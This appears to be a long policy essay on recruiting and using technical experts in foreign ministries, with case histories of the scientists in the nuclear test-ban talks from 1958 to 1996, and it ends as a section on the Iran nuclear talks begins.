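# Technical AI expertise in foreign ministries: recruiting it, keeping it and giving it influence

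## Why foreign ministries need technical experts and how they get them

A foreign ministry is the government department that conducts diplomacy, such as the US State Department or Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Most of its diplomats are generalists, trained to handle any subject and moved to a new post every two to four years. They negotiate over nuclear tests, greenhouse gases, cyber operations and now frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On all of these subjects a delegation has to judge technical claims, such as whether a monitoring system would detect cheating. A technical expert, someone with working knowledge of the relevant science or engineering, can make that judgement, while a diplomat who has only had a briefing mostly has to trust whoever wrote it.

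Ministries without technical experts may also lose work to other departments. *Competitive Expertise and Future Diplomacy* (2022), a comparison of seven foreign services by the University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS), found that domestic ministries were building their own international networks on climate, public health and cyber security, and warned that foreign ministries could become marginal. In *Disrupt the diplomat* (2026), Cargill, who runs the British conference centre Wilton Park, and Evans, principal of Britain's diplomatic college, write that many countries, if not all, now face the question of how much foreign ministries matter compared with the rest of government.

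### How a government makes a negotiating position

A negotiating position is what a government instructs its delegation to seek, accept or refuse. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), which codifies a 1955 circular, sets out how the United States makes one. Officials may not open talks on a treaty or other significant agreement, or even hold exploratory discussions, until the Secretary of State or an authorised officer approves in writing. The office that wants the talks drafts a memorandum requesting approval. The department's lawyers, its congressional affairs office and any other agency with a substantial interest in the subject, such as Defense or Commerce, must clear the memorandum. The office attaches a memorandum of law and, if it has one, a US draft of the agreement.

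The delegation may not present anything beyond its instructions to a foreign government as the US position. If the other side changes the draft or makes a counterproposal, the negotiators send it to Washington and wait for an answer, according to the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025). They sign only on a separate written instruction, after the lawyers and the relevant assistant secretaries have approved the final text.

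Technical knowledge can enter this process at several points. An engineer can help write the first draft, and a science agency can object during clearance. An adviser on the delegation can explain to the negotiators what a proposal would mean in practice, while specialists in the capital assess counterproposals. Somebody can check the final wording for technical mistakes. The US rules guarantee none of this. They require a memorandum of law with the request for authority, but no equivalent technical document, so a scientist may see the draft only if an interested agency employs one and shares it with them.

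Experts seem to have the most influence early in the process. In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, Rietig (2011) studied academics at the UN climate talks and interviewed 21 government representatives. She rated the academics' influence high while governments set their agendas and consulted, medium to high while they wrote their national positions, low once groups of countries had agreed a common position, and almost nil at the closing meeting of ministers and heads of government. An Irish delegate told her that the European Union had very little room to move once its members had agreed a position. Academics who joined a delegation as negotiators kept some influence for longer because they could work on the text. The ratings are Rietig's own judgement, and for some groups of countries they rest on two or three interviews. Still, the pattern is consistent with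 the US rules, under which reopening a position that many offices have cleared takes a lot of work.

### The generalist career

O.D. Skelton, who built Canada's foreign service between 1925 and 1941, wanted officers "capable of performing in widely different assignments at short notice". This was partly for a practical reason: Canada had only 30 foreign service officers in 1930, too few to keep a specialist for every subject. By 1967 it had 93 embassies, but the ministry's leaders were still arguing in the 1970s that it was too small for specialists, according to CIPS.

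Rotation erodes expertise because a diplomat spends months learning a technical subject, becomes useful and then leaves, and the successor starts again. Rietig (2014), in *‘Neutral’ experts?*, a follow-up to her climate study, found that deep knowledge, long involvement in the subject and personal networks made expert input useful to government representatives. A posting of two to four years limits all three.

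Promotion rules can make the loss worse. The best-documented example concerns language skills in Canada's foreign ministry. Learning Mandarin, Korean or Arabic can take a diplomat two years of full-time study, but several promotion rounds required recent experience of managing money or staff, which a full-time student cannot gain. The ministry began to correct for this in 2019. A survey that preceded the CIPS study, by the same researcher, covered 58 employees who had studied Arabic, Farsi, Turkish or Hebrew. Many had reached a high level and then declined a second posting in the region, largely because they thought the ministry did not value the skill in promotions. By 2022 only 23 per cent of diplomats in posts requiring a foreign language met the standard.

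Attempts to fix this tended not to last. A scheme to build careers in conflict management, with planned postings up to director level, ran from 2009 to 2011 and appears not to have survived a change of leadership. In 2016 the ministry launched a "competency passport" to record each officer's skills, but seems to have dropped it by 2022.

These findings are about languages and regions, and CIPS did not test whether they also apply to scientific knowledge. They probably do under the same promotion rules, since a scientist in a ministry is also unlikely to manage many people or large budgets. Trade policy experts in Canada are an exception. They joined the foreign ministry when it absorbed the trade service in 1982, and they have kept their standards and their identity as a group ever since. So a generalist service can keep specialists, at least when they arrive together and their subject has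 an obvious use.

### How much science diplomats learn

Ministries could also teach generalists some science. *Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Science Diplomacy Training* (Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher, 2025) examines how much of this they do. Both authors belong to AVRIST, a French association of current and former science attachés. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they and their colleagues surveyed 22 ministry officials, science attachés and diplomatic academy staff by semi-structured interview or, where they could not arrange one, by written questionnaire. The respondents came from Austria, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission.

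Where formal science training exists, new diplomats typically get only two or three days to two weeks of it. An American official described about one day on scientific issues in three or four months of general training. An Indian official described about ten days in six months, and a Swiss official put the share at 10 to 20 per cent of the first year. India also calls its diplomats back after 8, 15 and 25 years of service for three weeks of training, with sessions on subjects such as nuclear power, space and AI. No ministry in the survey offered a course labelled "science diplomacy", and the Canadian and Romanian respondents described no dedicated science training for career diplomats.

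The officials did not see this as an oversight. They described diplomats as generalists who call on others when a negotiation turns technical. India sends technical experts alongside its negotiators, and its official said, "We do not give training allowing people to become self-sufficient". British negotiators receive a briefing that covers the science, and the ministry may send its chief scientific adviser or a science attaché to support them. The Americans rely on other departments and on expert civil servants within the State Department. This can work well, but only if the diplomat recognises a technical question and the right colleague is free to answer in time.

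When Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher asked whether training was sufficient, 3 respondents said that it was, 9 said that it was not and 10, nearly half, gave no answer. These numbers are weak evidence, partly because they count people and not ministries. Four respondents dealt with Canada and three with France, but only one each with Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Many respondents work on science diplomacy and have some reason to want more of it. Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher acknowledge that the sample does not represent the world's ministries, and they failed to reach suitable contacts in Australia, Bulgaria, South Korea, Spain and Sweden. Respondents often gave vague answers about hours of training, partly because lectures on AI or other new technologies are included in broader courses, and some counted a briefing before a posting as training. The survey also did not measure whether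 training changed what diplomats did in negotiations. Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher do not recommend more courses everywhere and leave the balance between courses and briefings to each ministry.

### Four ways to obtain experts

A few days of lectures will not make a diplomat an expert, so ministries also bring experts in. They do this in four main ways, and most large ministries use more than one.

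The first way is to employ specialists permanently, as civil servants or as diplomats with a fixed subject. Some join through lateral entry, in which the service hires outsiders at mid-career rank. The State Department is now trying this in a pilot programme that began the year after it laid off many of its staff (Heckman, 2026, *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*). Career diplomats tend to dislike lateral entry because it takes places they hoped to win by promotion. Permanent specialists help a ministry retain knowledge, but they also need chances for promotion. Partly to provide these, Canada created a senior grade in 2004 with pay that overlapped that of junior executives.

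A ministry can instead appoint one senior adviser, usually called a chief scientific adviser, to cover all scientific matters for its leadership. S4D4C's *Skills for Science Advice in Foreign Policy*, a guide from an EU-funded project on science diplomacy, summarises the views of four former advisers from the United States, New Zealand, Japan and the United Kingdom on what makes the post work. They say the adviser needs good links with other departments, access to politicians and officials inside the ministry, a reputation among scientists, and a team to commission studies and write briefs. The team matters because no one person can know seismology, virology and machine learning, so the adviser is mainly a route to other experts.

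Fellows and secondees join a ministry for a limited time. Outside programmes, including several long-running US schemes, place scientists in ministries as fellows, usually for one or two years. Secondees work for the ministry but stay on the payroll of their home organisation. Both bring recent knowledge and cost the ministry little, but they leave about as soon as a rotating diplomat would. Ministries can also send diplomats to universities. According to Ruffini and Bonnafous-Boucher, the State Department has sent 12 to 15 diplomats annually in the past few years to spend a year at a university, working on fields such as cyber diplomacy.

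Finally, a ministry can borrow experts for a particular negotiation from a technical agency (a government laboratory, institute or science department outside the ministry). The EU's diplomatic service, for example, draws on the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU Satellite Centre. The experts keep their careers, equipment and colleagues at the agency, so their knowledge is not lost when the talks end. But the ministry depends on another organisation's priorities, and it still needs someone on its own staff who knows which expert to ask for.

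Experts can also influence diplomacy without any of these arrangements, through an epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defined this as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy in that field. Its members share values that motivate their work, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. They can come from different disciplines, and *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) stresses that they need not be scientists. Haas argued that governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain how a problem works. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to define their interests in similar ways, which makes agreement easier.

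Scholars disagree about how much influence experts have. Haas himself accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what a network of experts can achieve. De Donà (2023), who studied expertise in sustainable development, is more sceptical and concludes that experts remain subordinate to political actors and affect policy only in the rare openings that intergovernmental talks allow.

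### Understanding frontier AI and using AI tools

Foreign ministries already use AI, but mostly for office work. The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over the past two years and runs its own chatbot platform, StateChat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026). The American Foreign Service Association's *Beyond Borders* reports that Estonia's foreign ministry has AI tools for translation and for checking documents. This use also raises a safety question because, according to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), AI systems entered foreign-policy work before researchers had built ways to evaluate them for it.

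None of this prepares a diplomat to negotiate about frontier AI. A person can use a chatbot every day without knowing whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous capability, whether inspectors could verify a limit on computing power, or how soon a treaty's threshold would become outdated. A delegation would face these questions, and the number of staff trained on StateChat does not measure how many people in the department could answer them.

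People with the expertise for AI diplomacy seem to be scarce. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*, which describes a new university programme for officials, says diplomacy on advanced AI lacks several things that nuclear security, climate and trade diplomacy have, including experienced practitioners, well-connected expert networks and institutional memory. The Initiative has an interest in this diagnosis because it is offering to supply some of what it says is missing. However, RUSI's *Foreign Ministries and Cyber Power*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, also warns that states may respond badly to AI if they do not organise and fund their foreign ministries to understand it.

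### Four levels of evidence for influence

Hiring experts is easier than showing that they made a difference. Accounts of science in diplomacy often move from "a scientist was there" to "science shaped the treaty" with little in between. Four levels of evidence help to keep such claims apart:

1. An expert was present. Delegation lists and staff records can establish this.
2. Treaty or briefing text changed. Someone has to compare drafts and trace the new wording to the expert.
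3. The government's position changed. The instructions before and after the advice have to differ, and the advice has to be the reason.
4. The outcome changed. The agreement, or the failure to reach one, would have been different without the expert.

Documents can often settle the first two levels, but the last two need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government opposes inspections in March, a physicist briefs the minister in April, and new instructions in May accept inspections. The briefing may have caused the change, but an ally may have applied pressure in the same month, or the minister may have already decided to give way and asked for the physicist to help justify it. A simple search for changes would also miss an expert who talks a minister out of a bad concession, because the position stays the same.

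The academic literature defines influence by this comparison. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, hold that non-governmental organisations have influence when they deliberately pass on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. Their later work states explicitly that behaviour has to differ from what would have occurred otherwise. To check this, Haas suggested that researchers trace what the experts did and when, identify the plausible outcomes that their advice ruled out, and test other explanations. Researchers should also compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before and after. Diplomacy rarely offers a clean comparison, since there is only one of each treaty and the countries that listen to experts differ from the others in many ways. Claims at the third and fourth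 levels are therefore usually judgements of probability.

Participants' own accounts need particular care. In *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, Downie (2013) interviewed people who took part in US climate policy between 1993 and 2000 and noted the risk that they would exaggerate their own importance. He checked their accounts against those of their colleagues, published histories and archive documents. An expert's memoir that no other source supports is good evidence that the expert was there, but weak evidence of anything more.

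## The nuclear test ban: scientists at the talks, 1958–1996

Governments have negotiated a ban on nuclear test explosions in two main rounds. Talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from 1958 to 1963 led to a partial ban, which still allowed underground tests. From 1994 to 1996, a much larger group of countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. In both rounds the hardest technical question was whether anyone would notice a secret underground test. An explosion in the air or the sea is fairly easy to detect, but a deeply buried one may release no radioactive debris, and the only sign of it at a distance is seismic waves. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, so a monitoring network has to detect the waves and then work out what caused them.

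In 1958 eight governments sent experts to Geneva for seven weeks to agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats began negotiating. From 1976 to 1996 a standing expert group, appointed by governments, designed and tested a monitoring network before and during the treaty talks. Some of its members were still working on the treaty in the 2010s.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

By 1957 public alarm over radioactive fallout had pushed both superpowers to discuss a test ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and settle controls afterwards. The United States wanted controls first because it feared that the Soviet Union would test in secret. On 8 April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that ending tests was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower replied on 28 April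 that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev accepted on 9 May.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the two governments read this sentence differently. Soviet officials thought it meant that a treaty would follow and that the experts would only work out the details. The Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

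Three physicists, James Fisk, Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence, represented the United States, with about a dozen other physicists and seismologists to advise them. The State Department sent only three observers, all fairly junior. The Soviet delegation, under Yevgeni Federov, included Semyen Tsarapkin, a very senior foreign ministry official. So only the Soviet side had someone in the room who could judge the political meaning of a technical concession.

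The experts had very little data, because only one contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the American RAINIER test of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive). The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced that no seismic station more than 400 km away had detected it. After knowledgeable scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, because a station in Alaska had recorded a signal. The first figure had made monitoring look much too hard, but the second probably made it look too easy. Richards and Zavales found numerous signals of similar size in the Alaskan record within the same 24 hours, so someone who did not already know about the explosion could hardly have picked it out.

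The conference opened on 1 July and soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Most of the argument was about underground tests. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. To use this method, a network needs clear readings from several stations, and how many depends on how small an explosion it has to identify.

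Federov proposed 100 to 110 control posts and argued that existing earthquake stations could monitor for underground tests. The Western experts objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake at its own stations by switching a few wires. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, then calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations worldwide, if a clear first motion was required at five stations. Federov said the Soviet Union would not accept this.

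William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He put 100 to 110 of the posts on continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones. He believed the system would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage at one kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent. The Soviet experts estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. On 21 August the conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but it did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

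### How new data undid the agreement

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations from 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. All three nuclear powers tested extensively in the intervening weeks. On 5 January 1959 the chief US negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the American underground tests of October suggested that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given yield. If so, Penney's network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, and keeping the five-kiloton limit would take far more stations.

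The problem lay in the conversion between yield and seismic magnitude. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. If an explosion of five kilotons shakes the ground less than scientists had assumed, it looks like a smaller earthquake, and there are many more of those to confuse it with. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, apparently used this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

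Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The formula gives a yield of about 19 kilotons for magnitude 4.75. Using estimates like these, Romney told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

Romney was badly wrong, but he had little to go on, since only two of the eight underground explosions in the October series had produced useful seismic data. Later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, where the rock transmits the signal better. By the early 1970s seismologists had concluded that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for explosions was approximately zero.

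A second setback came from Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. He calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity. An expert panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. Hans Bethe recalled that Soviet scientists "seemed stunned" when he and Latter presented the theory to them in late 1959. They later accepted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice. The scientists at that meeting could not agree on a joint statement, and each of the three delegations wrote its own annex to the report.

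The Soviet scientists had a weak argument and a good one against the new American data. They complained that the seismometers differed from those the 1958 conference had specified, although the Americans said theirs had performed better in a comparison. They also objected that the Americans had averaged in readings from stations 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where seismic waves arrive unusually weak because of the structure of the Earth's mantle. Including these readings lowered the estimated magnitude of the explosions and made monitoring look harder.

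In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit, provided that everyone also paused tests below it, but did not accept the number of inspections. President Kennedy reorganised the American side in 1961, which led to a separate US arms control agency, but he kept both the limit and the demand for twenty inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

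### Who decides what is good enough

Richards and Zavales argue that the American scientists had been answering questions that were really political. Seismologists can estimate that a network will identify 90 per cent of events above five kilotons. Deciding whether that is enough, and whether the other side would gain from cheating below that size, requires a judgement of military and political risk. Richards and Zavales's main example is a panel under Bethe that advised the White House in April 1958, just before the conference. It reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of one or two kilotons. The panel, which included no diplomats or political scientists, also concluded that a ban carried small risks for the United States and large political advantages.

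The same thing seems to have happened in Geneva. Penney's five-kiloton figure was a midpoint between an American and a Soviet design, so the physicists were in effect bargaining, and the Americans had no senior diplomat beside them. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who led the opposition to a ban, complained that the experts had understated the system's limits and ignored deliberate evasion.

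Eisenhower's letter of April 1958 contains one reply to the criticism. The technical work has to come first because leaders cannot decide whether a risk is acceptable until they know how large it is. Another reply is that the scientists who thought a ban verifiable turned out to be closer to the truth than their opponents. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. With that network, monitoring would have been about ten times better still.

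This vindicates their seismology but does not fully answer the objection. Even if the Bethe panel was right about every station, it may have had no special competence to weigh the political advantages of a ban. Separating the technical and political questions would also have protected the scientists, since their opponents used the panel's political conclusions to discredit its technical ones.

By the four levels of evidence, the 1958 experts had real influence, though much of it did not last. They were certainly present, and the wording of a treaty draft also changed, with the Soviet draft of late 1958 relying on the conference's network for verification. The US government's position moved too. Eisenhower already favoured a ban, but Richards and Zavales write that the government felt compelled to show its commitment after the conference, and he made his offer within a day.

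The scientists who undid the agreement brought about the clearest change of position. In April 1959, three months after Wadsworth presented the new data, Eisenhower proposed to ban only tests in the atmosphere and the ocean. Negotiators had given the data as their reason, and the timing fits. Richards and Zavales judge that the belief in inadequate monitoring "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive treaty. The quarrel over inspections might have prevented it anyway. Romney's estimate was wrong by a factor of hundreds, but it probably influenced policy more than any other number in these talks.

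### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

For more than a decade after 1963, seismologists met diplomats in Geneva only occasionally. A meeting in July 1973 frustrated Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Establishment. They concluded that one-off meetings would lead nowhere and that experts needed to work together continuously, under a clear mandate from governments. This account comes from *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a keynote lecture at the test-ban treaty's science conference in Vienna in September 2025. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the 1973 meeting.

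Sweden proposed a permanent group of experts in 1976, and the disarmament conference in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, set it up on 22 July. In *Unfinished Business*, a history of the treaty published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Johnson (2009) writes that non-nuclear and non-aligned states insisted on the group partly to counter claims that nobody could verify an underground ban. Its mandate, however, was technical. The experts were to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way to send the data, and the centres that would process them, along with the costs. They did not have to say whether a ban was desirable or how much cheating a government could tolerate.

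Scientists from 16 countries came to the first session in August 1976. Over the first four sessions the number of countries rose to 27, including the Soviet Union and Britain. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in November 1982, and Dahlman chaired it from February 1983 to the end. Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR was scientific secretary for all twenty years. The group met 45 times, the last in August 1996. Individual experts wrote technical papers between and during sessions, and Ringdal compiled them into joint reports.

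The first full report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations. Each would routinely send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system. Data centres would use these summaries to locate events and could request the full recordings of any that looked interesting. Seismologists from ten countries had already suggested a network of 50 to 100 good stations in a 1969 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The group added a procedure that many governments had examined in detail and were prepared to try out.

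Politics limited how fast the group could work. For ten years the Soviet Union and its allies preferred small steps and objected to routine exchange of full recordings. In July 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested much greater use of digital recordings, and the group redesigned its system over the next three years. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe the change in atmosphere as radical. They do not suggest that the seismologists caused it. Gorbachev's government changed its policy, and the group already had a design it could improve.

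### Three trials of a worldwide network

The group tested its designs in three large trials, using mostly data from natural earthquakes. In the first, in 1984, stations exchanged only the short summaries, mainly over the meteorological system. In the second, in 1991, they also sent full recordings over faster links. The 1991 system handled 3.1 megabytes a day, whereas telex links in the 1970s had carried about 80 bits per second. Up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.

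The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and ran until February 2000. This time the group used a single data centre, in Arlington, and the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for most of it. By early 1996, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary stations, which form the core of the network, and 85 auxiliary stations, which help to locate events. The plan of August 1994 had called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. According to Console, more than 50 countries eventually took part.

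Ringdal assessed the first year in NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). He reported that one centre could process the expected volume of data, about ten times that of any existing seismic monitoring system, and that an international staff could run it. He also reported that recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected, and that many had needed money or technical help from others. Coverage was uneven, so many of the conclusions rested on a few well-covered regions. The system still needed more robust equipment to reach its target of 99 per cent reliability, and much more calibration to locate events to within the target of 1,000 square kilometres.

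That last figure, 1,000 square kilometres, is also the largest area the treaty allows inspectors to search. If the network's error is larger, they may look in the wrong place.

### What passed into the treaty

In December 1993 the Conference on Disarmament decided that the negotiators would take the group's work into account. Members presented their plan for the third trial to the negotiators in March 1994. A separate team of experts then designed the treaty's International Monitoring System. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976, led the team, and many of its other members also came from the group.

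The group's work is easy to see in the final treaty. The treaty lists 50 primary seismic stations, most of which had taken part in the third trial. The negotiators asked the group for a list of auxiliary stations, received 128 proposals and ended with 120 stations. They also adopted the idea of a single international data centre and the trial's way of running it. The Arlington centre handed its software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in stages, finishing in 2002.

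Experts in the room helped settle a dispute over one station. In late 1995 Marshall had agreement on 119 auxiliary stations when China asked for another, north of Norway, to listen for underwater explosions. Russia refused. During a break, Ringdal and his colleague Svein Mykkeltveit discussed what Norway could offer instead and settled on a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also record sound waves from the ocean after they struck the shore. The Norwegian delegation proposed it and the others accepted. The treaty lists Jan Mayen, but the account of how it was chosen comes from Ringdal and colleagues themselves.

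Marshall also separated technical from political questions better than the experts of 1958 had. His team prepared six options for the network. Four assumed that it should reliably detect explosions of one kiloton, and the others assumed five kilotons or 100 tons. After seeing the cost and performance of each, delegations chose one kiloton. When some of them worried that this would permit smaller tests, he explained that the figure was a basis for designing the network and did not affect what the treaty allowed. Johnson credits him with giving delegations that had few experts of their own more confidence in their decisions. She calls the design of the monitoring system the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations.

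Diplomats settled much else without the group, including several matters that had a large technical component:

- **Other technologies.** The group had worked only on seismology. The treaty also has 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that listen for low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that listen for explosions in the ocean. China wanted satellites and sensors for electromagnetic pulses as well. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system too expensive, and China eventually gave way.
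- **Interpretation of the data.** The United States wanted the data centre to process the measurements and leave all analysis to governments. Most others objected that few countries could do this analysis, and Germany took their side. In May 1996 they agreed that the centre would filter out events that were clearly natural, while each government would judge for itself whether a country had broken the treaty.
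- **Stations near test sites.** In January 1996 Russia complained that the network watched its Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada. The five nuclear powers settled this among themselves by adding a station in Nevada and upgrading one in Kazakhstan near the Chinese border.
- **Inspections.** China and the United States agreed late in the talks that an inspection would need at least 30 votes in a council of 51 states.
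- **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. India objected to this rule and blocked the text in Geneva, and Australia had to take it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The last of these decisions did the most damage, which better seismology would not have prevented. Nine of the 44 countries have not ratified the treaty, so it is not in force, although its monitoring network operates.

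The argument over interpretation also shows that an expert still represents a government. Ralph Alewine, an American member of the group who worked at ARPA, coordinated the negotiations on the data centre. Johnson writes that Alewine paid too little attention to countries with fewer technical resources. In one working paper, Alewine presented the option closest to the US position as the cheapest for the treaty organisation, although it would have been the most expensive for governments that wanted to do the analysis themselves.

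### Why the same people stayed

A diplomat on a posting of two to four years would have attended about five to nine of the group's 45 sessions. Many of the seismologists attended for much longer. Console's lecture includes a photograph of the group from March 1978, with 32 people named, and another from its final meeting in August 1996. At least eight people appear in both: Dahlman, Ringdal, Console, and experts from Canada, Germany, Japan, Bulgaria and the United States.

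They could do this because foreign ministries did not employ them, so none of them had to give up a promotion or move to another subject after three years. Dahlman spent his whole career at the Swedish defence research institute and retired in 2000 as its deputy director general, according to the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. Ringdal joined NORSAR in 1969 and directed it from 1977 to 1997. Marshall worked at Blacknest, the seismic monitoring branch of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The test ban was part of their normal work, and they benefited professionally because they published on the same problems they discussed in Geneva.

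Foreign ministries helped in smaller ways. In 1976, Norway's foreign ministry asked NORSAR to nominate experts, and it paid for their work in the group. It also paid for a 1985 workshop, suggested by a Norwegian diplomat in Geneva, that brought 84 people from 41 countries, mostly disarmament delegates, to see Norwegian seismic stations. The group's Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, was also senior science adviser to Sweden's foreign ministry, according to a short author profile in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

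This arrangement depended on ARPA, which wanted to observe Soviet tests and financed most of NORSAR's work. In November 1993, just as the Geneva conference was preparing to negotiate, the US Congress told ARPA to stop concentrating on seismic arrays because the technology was mature. NORSAR asked the Norwegian foreign ministry for ten million kroner a year, but the ministry refused. Norway came close to losing the team when its diplomats most needed it. Ringdal and colleagues write that NORSAR's existence depended on replacing the lost funding, which it did through a programme on nuclear safety in the far north that provided 2.1 million kroner for 1995, rising to 8.2 million for 1998.

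Scientists from the talks also took their expertise to the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. Dahlman led its working group on verification until 2006. Ringdal was a task leader there until 2016 and Mykkeltveit until 2019. Several other members joined the organisation's staff.

### How much the group changed

Almost all the detailed accounts come from members of the group. Ringdal was its secretary, Mykkeltveit was a Norwegian delegate from 1986, and Console had Mykkeltveit and the group's former conference secretary, Jenifer Mackby, review his lecture. Participants may overrate their own importance, as Downie warned about climate negotiators. Console told the 2025 conference that the group's work had been crucial in testing components of the monitoring system, and he stressed the smooth transition to Vienna. He said much less about difficulties than Ringdal had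 in 1996. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, is more independent of the group, and she agrees that the treaty benefited from the group's preparation. But she had also campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, so she had reasons to welcome evidence that a ban was verifiable.

The evidence is strong on the first two levels. The experts were present, and anyone can compare the station lists from the third trial with those in the treaty. Showing that they changed a government's position is much harder. Norway and Sweden supported a ban before the group existed, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate after the Cold War had ended and several of them had stopped testing. The strongest examples may be smaller decisions, such as Russia's and China's acceptance of the Jan Mayen station.

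Comparing the treaty's monitoring methods gives a rough idea of how much the seismologists' group mattered. Seismology had twenty years of joint preparation, while the methods for detecting radioactive particles, low-frequency sound and underwater explosions had little shared international experience. Negotiators still agreed on networks for all of these within about two years, so the treaty would probably have had a monitoring system without the group. But the newer networks could use the data centre that the seismologists had built, and the conference left out satellites partly because few countries knew much about them. The group most likely saved time and removed one argument against a ban, which may have mattered a good deal because the political opening was short.

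### Copying the group for nuclear disarmament

The group's reputation has led others to propose a similar one for verifying that countries dismantle their nuclear warheads. The UN General Assembly voted 175 to none for a group of governmental experts on the subject, which was due to meet in 2018 and 2019. VERTIC, a British verification organisation, planned four regional consultations, in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, on whether to follow it with a standing Group of Scientific Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) reports that VERTIC took the seismic group as its precedent.

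The seismologists' approach could be difficult to copy. They could practise on earthquakes, which happen every day and are not secret, yet the Soviet Union still took ten years to agree to exchange full recordings freely. Warhead inspectors would be dealing with some of the most closely guarded objects that governments own, and a group on frontier AI would run into similar secrecy at companies. A new group would also need institutes willing to pay its members for a long time without a treaty in sight; the seismologists worked for 17 years before governments agreed to negotiate.

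## The Iran nuclear talks: experts lent by national laboratories

The seismologists in Geneva belonged to institutes that kept them on the same subject for decades. The United States has a much larger reserve of such specialists in its Department of Energy's national laboratories, and it drew on the laboratories heavily in the Iran nuclear talks of 2013–2015. On 14 July 2015, Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions.

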